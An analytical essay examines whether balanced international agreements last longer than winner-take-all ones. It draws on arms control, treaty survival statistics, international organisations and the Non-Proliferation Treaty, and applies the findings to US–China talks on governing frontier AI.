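# Do balanced international agreements last longer? Arms control, shared infrastructure and the joint control of frontier AI

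## The question and the state of international AI agreements

A common claim about international politics is that balanced arrangements, which give every party enough to make it want to stay, last longer than winner-take-all arrangements, in which one party gets most of the gains or control. The argument is that a party left with little will try to overturn the terms as soon as it can. The evidence from peace settlements, arms control treaties, and jointly owned canals and satellite systems is mixed.

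The claim that balanced agreements last longer now matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government with a strong AI industry can race to reach decisive capabilities before its rivals, or it can seek joint control, under which no state can decide alone how to train or deploy frontier AI. The better choice depends heavily on how long each result would last. If winning the race gave a state a commanding position for only three years, until rivals copied, stole or destroyed what it had, while an agreement would have held for thirty, sharing control could bring a larger total gain despite bringing less each year. If the lead would last thirty years and the agreement only three, racing would be the better choice, because a government that slowed down for the agreement would lose its lead and then the agreement as well.

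American officials often talk as if the country that wins the AI race would keep its advantage. "Whoever wins AI wins", President Donald Trump said of relations with China (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side in AI talks with China, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Whether the winner could keep that advantage is the point in dispute.

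### Training, deployment and the points of control

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function. Its learned numbers, called model weights, start out close to random. During training, a program feeds the model text in small pieces (tokens), has it predict the next piece, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the model further on worked answers and on tasks, such as coding problems, where a computer can score the result.

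Engineers count training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, in operations (FLOP). A standard estimate for the main stage is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The factor 6 stands for about two operations per weight and token to make the prediction, and about four to work out the correction. Take a trillion weights and twenty trillion tokens, round figures for illustration. The run then needs 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An H200, one of the AI chips of the American company Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 100,000 of them would need about 35 days. They would draw on the order of 100 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use.

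Deployment means putting the finished model to use. Most developers keep the weights on their own servers and answer requests over the internet. Some publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model. Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. At two bytes per weight, the model in the example is a two-terabyte file, which fits on a wallet-sized drive, and about twenty H200s could run a copy.

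These proportions determine what a state can obtain. Chips are physical goods that very few firms can make, so a government with authority over those firms can license chip sales, as the United States does. The H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China had ordered few of them while it tries to build its own chips, and guessed that it was many years behind. If China catches up, US licensing will no longer limit which chips it can get.

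A company that cannot import chips can still rent time on them abroad, which makes the data centre a second point of control. On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export licensing, issued a rule to address this. According to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026), the rule restricts large-scale use of data centres by companies headquartered in China and requires exporters to obtain a licence for certain shipments of advanced computing technology to or within five countries, including Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand. A state also has ordinary legal power over data centres on its own soil, and can require operators to register, report large training runs, admit inspectors or shut down.

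Weights are harder to control. A state can order developers to guard them and forbid their publication, but a thief can copy the file without removing the original, and nobody can recall weights that are already public. Control over access means rules about who may use a model and for what, such as tests before release or a ban on certain customers. These rules work only while the weights are on machines whose operator follows the rules.

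In each of these cases, one state acts alone. Under joint control, several states would jointly control one or more of the same points, for instance by requiring each other's consent to any training run above a set amount of compute.

### Arms control and confidence-building measures

A regime is the set of rules, bodies and habits that states use to govern an issue together. States that want a regime for a dangerous technology can start by limiting the technology or by talking about it, which are very different approaches.

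Arms control is an agreement among states to limit some part of their military capability. When the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of strategic missile launchers in 1972, each gave up the option of building more and had reason to check whether the other complied. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting military capability. The best-known example is the hotline between Moscow and Washington. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two governments had no fast, direct way to reach each other. They signed a memorandum in Geneva in June 1963 and the line opened that August, as 陈 (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, recounts for Chinese state television.

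### What the United States and China have agreed

Talks between the United States and China on AI go back to 2023, when their leaders met in San Francisco and agreed to start an official dialogue. The dialogue took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. 陈's chronology lists nothing more until May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and the leaders agreed in principle to hold government talks on AI.

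In September 2026, before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and the American side proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). So the two countries are discussing AI partly through their trade negotiators, alongside tariffs.

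At the summit, the leaders agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology. The Chinese account, which Lonergan quotes, adds that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that "AI must be kept under human control".

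Bessent described the purpose more fully in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that China's public summary listed no such work.

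Little is known about how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for it, or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, EconoTimes still found no public information on who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the channel is already running. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society and a former Australian prime minister, told Chinese television in early October that as far as he knew it was, but five weeks later Bessent spoke of an agreement to establish it.

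The gaps matter because a warning is useful only if the government receiving it understands it. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for notice and response, one government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. To the targeted country, an AI agent that broke into a network on its own initiative would look much like an intruder acting on orders.

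Lonergan warns against overrating the September measures, arguing that they are not arms control. They would not restrain AI innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between the two, and they include no means of enforcement or verification (checking that the other parties comply). Lonergan proposes judging them as confidence-building measures, by whether they make accidental escalation less likely.

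Neither government gave up a chip, a training run or a model in September, so neither has much to gain by walking away. If the channel is still open in ten years, that will not show that an agreement with real limits would also have lasted. Nor does requiring few concessions guarantee survival. The dialogue that opened in Geneva in 2024 required as few, and it seems to have lapsed after one session.

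### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's report gives two slightly inconsistent versions of what was agreed. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picked its own target in a border skirmish would break the first rule but might well be allowed under the second, which covers only major operations.

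On either reading, the understanding goes further than the Lima statement of 2024, which called for human control only over the use of nuclear weapons and asked only for prudence and responsibility in military AI generally. A binding version would be arms control, because it would limit what armed forces may do with AI. The understanding is far from binding. Neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, nine days after the meeting. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target, or approves a list of two hundred in a minute.

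The other discussions of AI in Shenzhen were even less substantial. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also spoke against strong regulation and promised not to allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for AI to remain under human control. A three-way meeting with President Vladimir Putin of Russia on the same day produced a declaration on nuclear risk and other matters, but no new agreement on advanced technology.

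Bessent sees no conflict between the military understanding and the contest for supremacy. He said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The American position thus combines a winner-take-all aim with a few precautions against accidents. The new chip rule came out three days before the summit.

It is also unclear how much of this would last after the two men leave office. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, had been more hopeful after the September summit, telling ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis mechanisms looked like an effort to make stability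 more durable. Institutions of that kind can carry an agreement past a change of leader, but so far these have only a name and a planned agenda.

### Wider proposals

Other governments have an interest in what the two leading powers arrange, and China, at least, says the arrangement should extend beyond the two of them. Asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel and will also keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

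In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Independent checks would add something missing from the measures between Washington and Beijing. But the compact is still a proposal, and none of its four headings would let states decide jointly on AI training. Trump's words in Shenzhen also suggest that the United States would resist anything strict.

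Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December 2026, no joint control of frontier AI exists, so there is no record of such an arrangement lasting or failing. The evidence has to come from other fields, where states have tried to divide, limit or share something each wanted for itself.

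## What it means for an agreement to last

Evidence from other fields can show whether balanced arrangements last longer only if "lasting" is clearly defined. In the simplest sense, the legal one, an agreement lasts as long as its text stays in force, until it expires or the parties end it. But people who call an agreement durable often mean that the parties keep complying with it, or that it still makes them act differently from how they would without it. They may also mean that it could survive a shock, such as a war, a change of government or a new weapon.

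The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 has lasted only in the legal sense. Nobody ever terminated it, and the US State Department still lists it among the treaties in force. Its signatories renounced war as an instrument of national policy, but Japan, one of the original fifteen, invaded Manchuria in 1931, in the pact's first serious crisis. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. Some legal scholars credit the pact with a slower effect on how states treat conquest, but it did not prevent these invasions.

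An agreement can also change behaviour even while the parties cheat on it. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers scrapped battleships and gave up building others. Yet Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, describe it as both the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. The treaty allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions weighed closer to 36,000. One Italian and one Japanese cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%. Robert Kaufman, whom they quote, found that the Japanese "broke the rules seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely".

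Good compliance, in turn, can go with little effect. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and emissions fell. Downs and colleagues cite two studies which concluded that the protocol mostly wrote down cuts that the polluting countries were ready to make anyway. Most of the cuts came before ratification. (Both studies concern the early limits, which the parties went on to tighten into a full phase-out.)

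An agreement's age may be very weak evidence that it can withstand shocks, because it may not have faced any yet. The US–China channel for AI incidents could stay open for decades without a serious incident and then fail in the first hour of one.

A government that slows its AI development under an agreement relies on its rivals to comply, and it gains nothing from an agreement that stays in force while they break it. Most large studies still measure how long agreements stay legally in force. Governments publish when agreements begin and end, but they hide their cheating, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the agreement.

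### Agreements that have not ended yet

Even legal survival is hard to measure, because many agreements are still in force. In an invented example of five treaties, three ended after 5, 12 and 20 years, and two are still in force after 30 and 50 years. The three that ended lasted 12.3 years on average, but this figure leaves out the two longest-lasting treaties because they have not ended. Averaging all five ages gives 23.4 years, which is still too low because it treats the two surviving treaties as if they had ended today.

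Statisticians call a case like these two right-censored: the observer knows that the treaty lasted at least 30 or 50 years, but not how long it will last in the end. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study closes, uses that partial knowledge. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, looks at each moment when a treaty ended and asks what share of the treaties that had lasted until then got past it. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated chance of surviving from the start:

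S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all endings up to year t,

where n is the number of treaties still in force just before an ending and d is the number that end at that point.

| Year of ending | In force just before | Share that continue | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 20 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 |

Estimated survival stays at 0.4 from year 20 to year 50, when the data end. The median lifetime is 20 years, the point at which survival first falls to a half or less.

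The method is more useful when some of the treaties are young. Suppose the treaty that lasted 12 years had instead been signed 12 years ago and was still in force. It would count among the treaties in force when the first one ends in year 5, then drop out of the calculation before year 20. Estimated survival after year 20 becomes 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53, and the median is unknown because the estimate is still above half when the data stop. This assumes that young treaties have the same prospects as older ones had at their age. If states have recently begun to sign less durable agreements, the estimate will be too high.

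The final estimate of 0.4 is also imprecise. With only five treaties, its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.8. Datasets limited to arms control have the same weakness because arms control has produced few major treaties.

The hazard rate is the chance that an agreement ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The five treaties were in force for a combined 117 years and ended three times, so their average hazard is 3/117, or 2.6% a year. Even a small change in this rate greatly affects an agreement's chance of lasting for decades. An agreement needs a steady hazard of no more than about 2.3% a year to have an even chance of lasting thirty years, the span in the comparison between racing and agreeing at the start. At 10% a year, its chance of lasting that long is about 4%.

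To find out whether some feature makes agreements last longer, researchers usually fit a model that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1972:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx).

Here h₀(t) is the hazard at age t for an agreement without the feature, and x is 1 for agreements that have it and 0 for the rest. The data determine β. If exp(β) is 0.5, the risk of ending in any year is half as high for agreements with the feature as for agreements of the same age without it. In principle the feature could be balance, and a researcher could code each agreement as balanced or not and estimate the ratio.

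### Agreements that require little

Such a comparison is problematic because states choose what they sign. Downs and colleagues raised this point against a group of scholars, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, who had noticed that states mostly comply with their agreements although hardly anyone punishes violations. These scholars inferred that enforcement matters little. They argued that states break rules mainly because the rules are ambiguous, because states lack the capacity to carry them out, or because circumstances change, and they recommended clearer procedures, technical help and openness.

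Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but reject the inference drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise tend to avoid promises that they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may show only that the promises were easy to keep.

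The difficulty of the music corresponds to the depth of an agreement, by which they mean how far it requires states to depart from what those states would otherwise have done. The deeper the agreement, the more a party can gain by cheating. In their model of a trade treaty, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each side expects a violation to bring two rounds of retaliation. As the cuts grow, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

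The arms control record up to the late 1980s looks shallow by this measure. The 1972 American–Soviet freeze on missile launchers restricted the two countries little at the time, since the United States was not building any land-based launchers and the Soviet Union could finish those it was building. SALT II, the 1979 follow-up, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

Any comparison of balanced and unbalanced treaties has to account for depth, because balance and depth are probably related. When every party must consent, negotiators may remove any term that one of them finds painful, which leaves a shallow treaty. A victor can demand much more of a defeated state. Suppose, for illustration, that balance has no effect on survival, and that shallow treaties end at a rate of 1% a year and deep ones at 5%. After twenty years, 82% of the shallow treaties and 36% of the deep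 ones remain. If four in five balanced treaties are shallow, but only one in five unbalanced treaties are, then 73% of the balanced treaties survive, compared with 45% of the unbalanced ones. A researcher who ignored depth would wrongly attribute the whole difference to balance.

Failed negotiations also distort the comparison. A party that expects to want to leave a balanced arrangement soon can refuse to sign it, so the arrangement never enters the data. A loser often has to accept imposed terms even if it expects to want to leave them soon. The data therefore exclude some balanced arrangements that would probably have ended early, but are more likely to include imposed ones with the same prospects. Studies of peace after war have the same problem.

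The bias could also go in the opposite direction. Rivals who distrust each other may insist on equal limits where the stakes are highest, while a weak state may accept unequal terms on a minor matter and keep to them for generations. Researchers cannot tell which bias is larger without measuring the depth of agreements.

One remedy is to compare agreements of similar depth, but measuring depth depends on a guess about what would have happened without the agreement. START, the American–Soviet treaty of 1991, cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30% and the warheads it covered by about 40%. Those cuts are deep compared with the arsenals of the time, but Downs and colleagues doubt that comparison, because the Soviet political system that had built up its side of those arsenals was gone soon afterwards. They remark that nobody would judge how much NATO restrains Germany by comparing German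 behaviour now with German behaviour during the war.

### How long American agreements last

Several studies have nonetheless looked for general patterns across large numbers of agreements. One of the largest, Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, uses American law's distinction between treaties and executive agreements, which are equally binding under international law. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, whereas Congress has often authorised executive agreements in advance by ordinary law, and in some fields the president can make them alone. Nyarko took all 7,966 treaties and executive agreements that the State Department's list of treaties in force reported from 1982 to 2012, and used survival analysis to study how long each stayed in force.

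Treaties lasted significantly longer, even after Nyarko controlled for other influences on how long agreements last. He argues that a president will make the political effort to win over the Senate only for a promise that the country means to keep. Foreign governments can therefore read the choice of a treaty as a sign of commitment.

That explanation is a form of selection. If presidents reserve treaties for their firmest commitments, pushing a shaky agreement through the Senate would not necessarily make it firmer. In a reply to the study, the political scientist Koremenos (2019) notes that Nyarko uses long life as a proxy for durability. This proxy can mislead, because an agreement to fund a three-year project counts as short-lived even if it ends on schedule after doing everything its parties wanted.

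### Which international organisations end

International organisations have a clearer beginning and end than most agreements because they have members, meetings and an office. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) starts from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count, in which 218 of the 561 organisations that states have founded since 1815 no longer exist. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average. Debre and Dijkstra estimate a median lifetime of about 65 years from a sample of 150. The two studies define an ending somewhat differently, and the sample of 150 includes a few prominent survivors, such as the United Nations, that the researchers added by hand. But a good part of the gap has the same cause as in the example of the five invented treaties. The 23-year average includes only organisations that ended, while the 65-year median also takes into account the years of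 those still running.

International organisations are most likely to end early on. About half of the endings in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data came within twenty years of the founding. Organisations with a worldwide membership were much less likely to end than regional ones, and European regional bodies ended at seven times the rate of global ones. Technical bodies, such as those that standardise post or telecommunications, did well. Security organisations did worst, although that result is statistically significant only if an organisation with a successor counts as having survived. An organisation for the joint control of frontier AI would be new, would deal with security and might well start with very few members, all of which would put it in the groups at greater risk. It is doubtful, however, that a wide membership is what makes organisations last, because successful organisations attract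 members.

Debre and Dijkstra tested several explanations at once with Cox models. Of the 150 organisations, 89 still existed in 2014, 36 had died outright, 16 had been replaced by a new organisation and 9 had become part of an existing one. The clearest result was that organisations with more than fifty permanent employees were far less likely to die. The coefficients imply that they faced about a quarter of the yearly risk over the whole period, and about a ninth since 1945. Only four of these large organisations died, among them the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that officials broker compromises, find new tasks and lobby for money when a member stops paying.

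This effect may be smaller than it appears. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that major powers may give large staffs to organisations they already intend to keep. Also, when staff numbers were missing, mostly for organisations that had failed, the researchers coded the organisation as small unless the literature suggested a sizeable bureaucracy. A poorly documented organisation could therefore be classed as small partly because it had failed.

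The uneven spread of power among members, the study's most direct measure of balance, had no significant effect on whether an organisation died or was replaced by another. Clauses for withdrawal or amendment, which negotiators include so that an agreement can adapt, had no significant effect either. This is weak evidence against the claim that balanced agreements last longer. The study covered only 36 deaths, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. It also measured the balance of power rather than gains, and a weak member may gain a lot from an organisation that a strong one dominates. Organisations whose members' interests diverged, as measured by their votes in the UN General Assembly, were more likely to be replaced but not more likely to die.

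An agreement that has been replaced may not have ended completely. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 major organisations that states had terminated and found that 21 continued in part, through legal and institutional ties or assets that passed to a successor. The International Refugee Organization, for instance, shaped the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees. A state that wants a rival to stay within limits needs those limits to continue, but they can do so under a different agreement.

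### When states walk out

An organisation can also outlast a member's commitment to it. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 387 withdrawals by states from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across more than 500 organisations. By some calculations, governments carry out about 10% of their threats to leave. After about half of these withdrawals, the state came back. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, under President Reagan, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave once more on 31 December 2026. A survival study that stopped at the first exit would miss most of this history.

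States are more likely to leave if their preferences have moved away from the other members' or if their power is declining. The finding on preferences fits the claim that parties stay while an arrangement gives them enough. The finding on power fits it less well, since the claim might lead one to expect rising states to leave because they accepted the terms when they were weak. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that a rising state has reason to wait because it will be able to bargain for better terms later, while a declining state does better to force a decision before its influence shrinks further.

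The study finds no clear link between withdrawals and the end of an organisation. The departure of a founding member raises the risk that the organisation will end, but the departure of an economically powerful state can help it survive, since the remaining members may agree more easily. This offers little reassurance about an agreement between the United States and China, because every organisation in the study began with at least three members, whereas a bilateral agreement ends when either side leaves.

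### Whether treaties change behaviour

None of these studies shows that the agreements accomplished anything while they lasted. The broadest evidence on whether treaties work comes from a review that Steven Hoffman and co-authors published in 2022. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team spent ten years on the project, searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies and found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for those on trade and finance.

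This result is more striking because states that already behave as a treaty requires are the most likely to join it, which should make treaties look more effective than they are. But a treaty that changes what all states consider acceptable will also change the conduct of states outside it, so comparing members with non-members will miss part of its effect. The review's findings also depend on which treaties researchers chose to evaluate.

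In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman recommend enforcement mechanisms to make treaties in other fields more effective. These mechanisms were the only feature under the negotiators' control that their review linked to better results. Downs and colleagues had already used trade as one of their main examples. Under the old world trade agreement, member states had authorised retaliation against a violator only once. When they negotiated deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also set up the World Trade Organization, in which retaliation goes ahead unless all members object. Tougher enforcement does not seem to drive states away, since von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that they were no more likely to leave organisations that had it.

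## What balanced and winner-take-all arrangements are

Debre and Dijkstra measured balance as an even spread of power among an organisation's members. People also call an arrangement balanced when the parties have an equal say in decisions, or when each gains enough to want to stay. An arrangement can meet any one of these conditions without the others.

### Equal capability, equal say and sufficient gains

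Equal capability means that the parties have, or are allowed to have, about the same amount of whatever the agreement governs. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. The naval treaty of 1922 was unequal in this sense because it allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States could keep.

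Equal say means that every party has the same formal power over joint decisions, through one vote each or a veto each. The UN General Assembly gives Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, the same vote as China. Other bodies deliberately give some members more power than others. Intelsat, which ran communications satellites, weighted its members' votes by how much they used the system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, guarantees 13 of the 35 seats on its board to states with advanced nuclear technology, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

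Sufficient gains means that each party gets at least as much from the arrangement as from its outside option, which is what it would get without an agreement. An equal split of 100 can fail this test, because a state that could get 60 on its own has no reason to accept 50.

New START shows how little the two kinds of equality can do to keep a country cooperating when it does not gain enough from the agreement. The treaty had equal ceilings and a joint commission that decided by consensus, so either country could block the commission's work by staying away. Wasil and colleagues recount that the commission did not meet after October 2021, that Russia halted inspections in August 2022, and that Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The ceilings were still equal, but Russia had presumably concluded that it no longer gained enough from cooperating.

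An equal say can make an arrangement less useful. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms exports, decide by consensus, and Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists by itself.

### Force, a lead and accepted dominance

"Winner-take-all" is just as loose a term. It can describe a settlement that the winner imposes by force, such as the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk of March 1918, in which Germany made Russia give up much of its western territory. The treaty lasted eight months. It ended because Germany lost the war in the west, and the Soviet government annulled it two days after the armistice. Under the argument for balance, we would instead expect Russia to have overturned the treaty by recovering its strength.

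A state can also win a monopoly by being first. From 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. No agreement created this monopoly, so there were no terms to break, and it lasted until a rival caught up. A government that hopes to win the AI race wants a monopoly of this kind, and agreements that ended early are poor evidence of how long such a monopoly would last.

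In other cases, the weaker parties accept one party's dominance because they benefit from it. The American armed forces run the GPS navigation satellites and foreign users have no vote, but much of the world relies on the signal because it is free and a substitute costs billions. However, China and the European Union eventually paid for their own systems, partly because they did not want to depend on one that Washington controlled.

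One kind of arrangement can turn into another. After defeating Japan, the United States occupied it and largely wrote its constitution. When the occupation ended in 1952, Japan kept the constitution and became an American ally.

Accepted dominance creates a problem for the claim, because it is winner-take-all in control but may be balanced in gains. Coercion is also a problem, because a state may stay in an agreement either for its benefits or because a stronger state would punish it for leaving. Either way, the state prefers the agreement to its outside option, but its reason for staying should greatly affect how long the agreement lasts. A shopkeeper who pays for a burglar alarm and one who pays protection money both prefer paying to not paying, but only the first would keep paying if the threatening neighbour moved away.

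### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a good test of these definitions because it is unequal by design and has been in force since 1970. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

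Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states promise not to build or receive nuclear weapons, and accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to use civilian nuclear energy and to exchange related equipment and knowledge. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help anyone else make them, but the treaty does not require them to admit inspectors. Under Article VI, every party must also "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Gibbons (2021) describes this clause as a "watered down" response to demands for a commitment to disarm.

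The treaty also gives some parties more say in decisions than others, though the difference is less stark. An amendment needs a majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the IAEA's board. But the conferences that review the treaty every five years work by consensus, so almost any party can block a joint statement.

Whether the non-nuclear states gain enough is harder to judge. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American think tank, points out that nobody could force these states to give up the right to build weapons, so the rules had to satisfy their core interests. Perhaps their largest gain is that their neighbours give up the bomb as well. Two rivals that each want a weapon mainly because the other might get one are both better off if neither does, even if the five recognised nuclear states never disarm. Many non-nuclear states also had a superpower's protection.

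A state without a nuclear industry gives up almost nothing by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For such states the treaty is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, so its total of 191 parties is less impressive than it sounds. States that could have built a weapon are a better test. More than thirty have explored the idea, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. However, the states that most wanted the bomb could stay out of the treaty. Of the nine, five are recognised by the treaty as nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left.

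### Collusion between the superpowers

Some scholars see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a grand bargain that most states joined because it suited them, while others see a cartel that the nuclear powers run for their own benefit. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the bargain and the cartel each need the other to work. A few states want nuclear weapons whatever others do, and only coercion by the superpowers can stop them. Coercion takes so many resources that the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply willingly. Those states need to expect that someone will restrain the others, because otherwise their own restraint would leave them exposed.

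The superpowers also had to act together. If Washington had punished its allies for seeking the bomb while Moscow let its own allies pursue it, the United States would have strained its alliances to its rival's benefit. According to Coe and Vaynman, both superpowers had learned from experience how difficult an ally becomes once it has nuclear weapons, the Americans with France and the Soviets with China. Coe and Vaynman found support for their theory in the negotiating record and in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply. The theory implies that the treaty has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies.

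*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) collects assessments of the argument by several historians and political scientists. Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China caused the change. He writes that Moscow's main concern was West Germany, and that the superpowers came to terms because the Soviet Union had become able to strike the United States, which gave both a reason to stabilise the Cold War. If Nuti is right, rough equality between the two strongest states helped them to keep all other states in a lesser position.

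Alliances also supported the treaty, because a country under American protection had less need of its own bomb. In the same forum, Hal Brands questions how much the promise of protection contributed in places such as West Germany and South Korea, where American troops were also present. A guarantee is hard to classify as either benefit or coercion, because the protector can also threaten to withdraw it.

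### The extension of 1995

Both superpowers wanted the treaty to be permanent, but other states, including Switzerland, Italy and West Germany, objected. The negotiators settled on a term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty for a fixed period or indefinitely. The non-nuclear states could therefore demand progress on disarmament in exchange for their votes.

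They got little for those votes, according to *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025), which attributes the outcome to American power after the Soviet collapse. Indonesia wanted extensions of 25 years at a time, Venezuela wanted only five years, and the United States insisted on a permanent extension without conditions. The United States needed a majority of all parties, so absent states would in effect count against it, and only 84 of 140 had come to the previous conference. The conference moved, at an American agency's suggestion, from Geneva to New York, where more small states have diplomats. The US Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, paid to fly in a delegate from Palau. In the end 174 states took part.

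American officials also applied pressure. Shortly before the conference, Secretary of State Warren Christopher pointed out that American aid had saved Mexico's economy from collapse. President Clinton sent what *The New York Times* called "tough messages" to Mexico and Egypt. When Venezuela dropped its opposition, its ambassador resigned and attributed his government's change of position to pressure. The United States also maintained that the treaty would continue if the conference failed, so opponents would gain nothing by blocking a decision. On 11 May 1995 the parties agreed by consensus to extend the treaty indefinitely.

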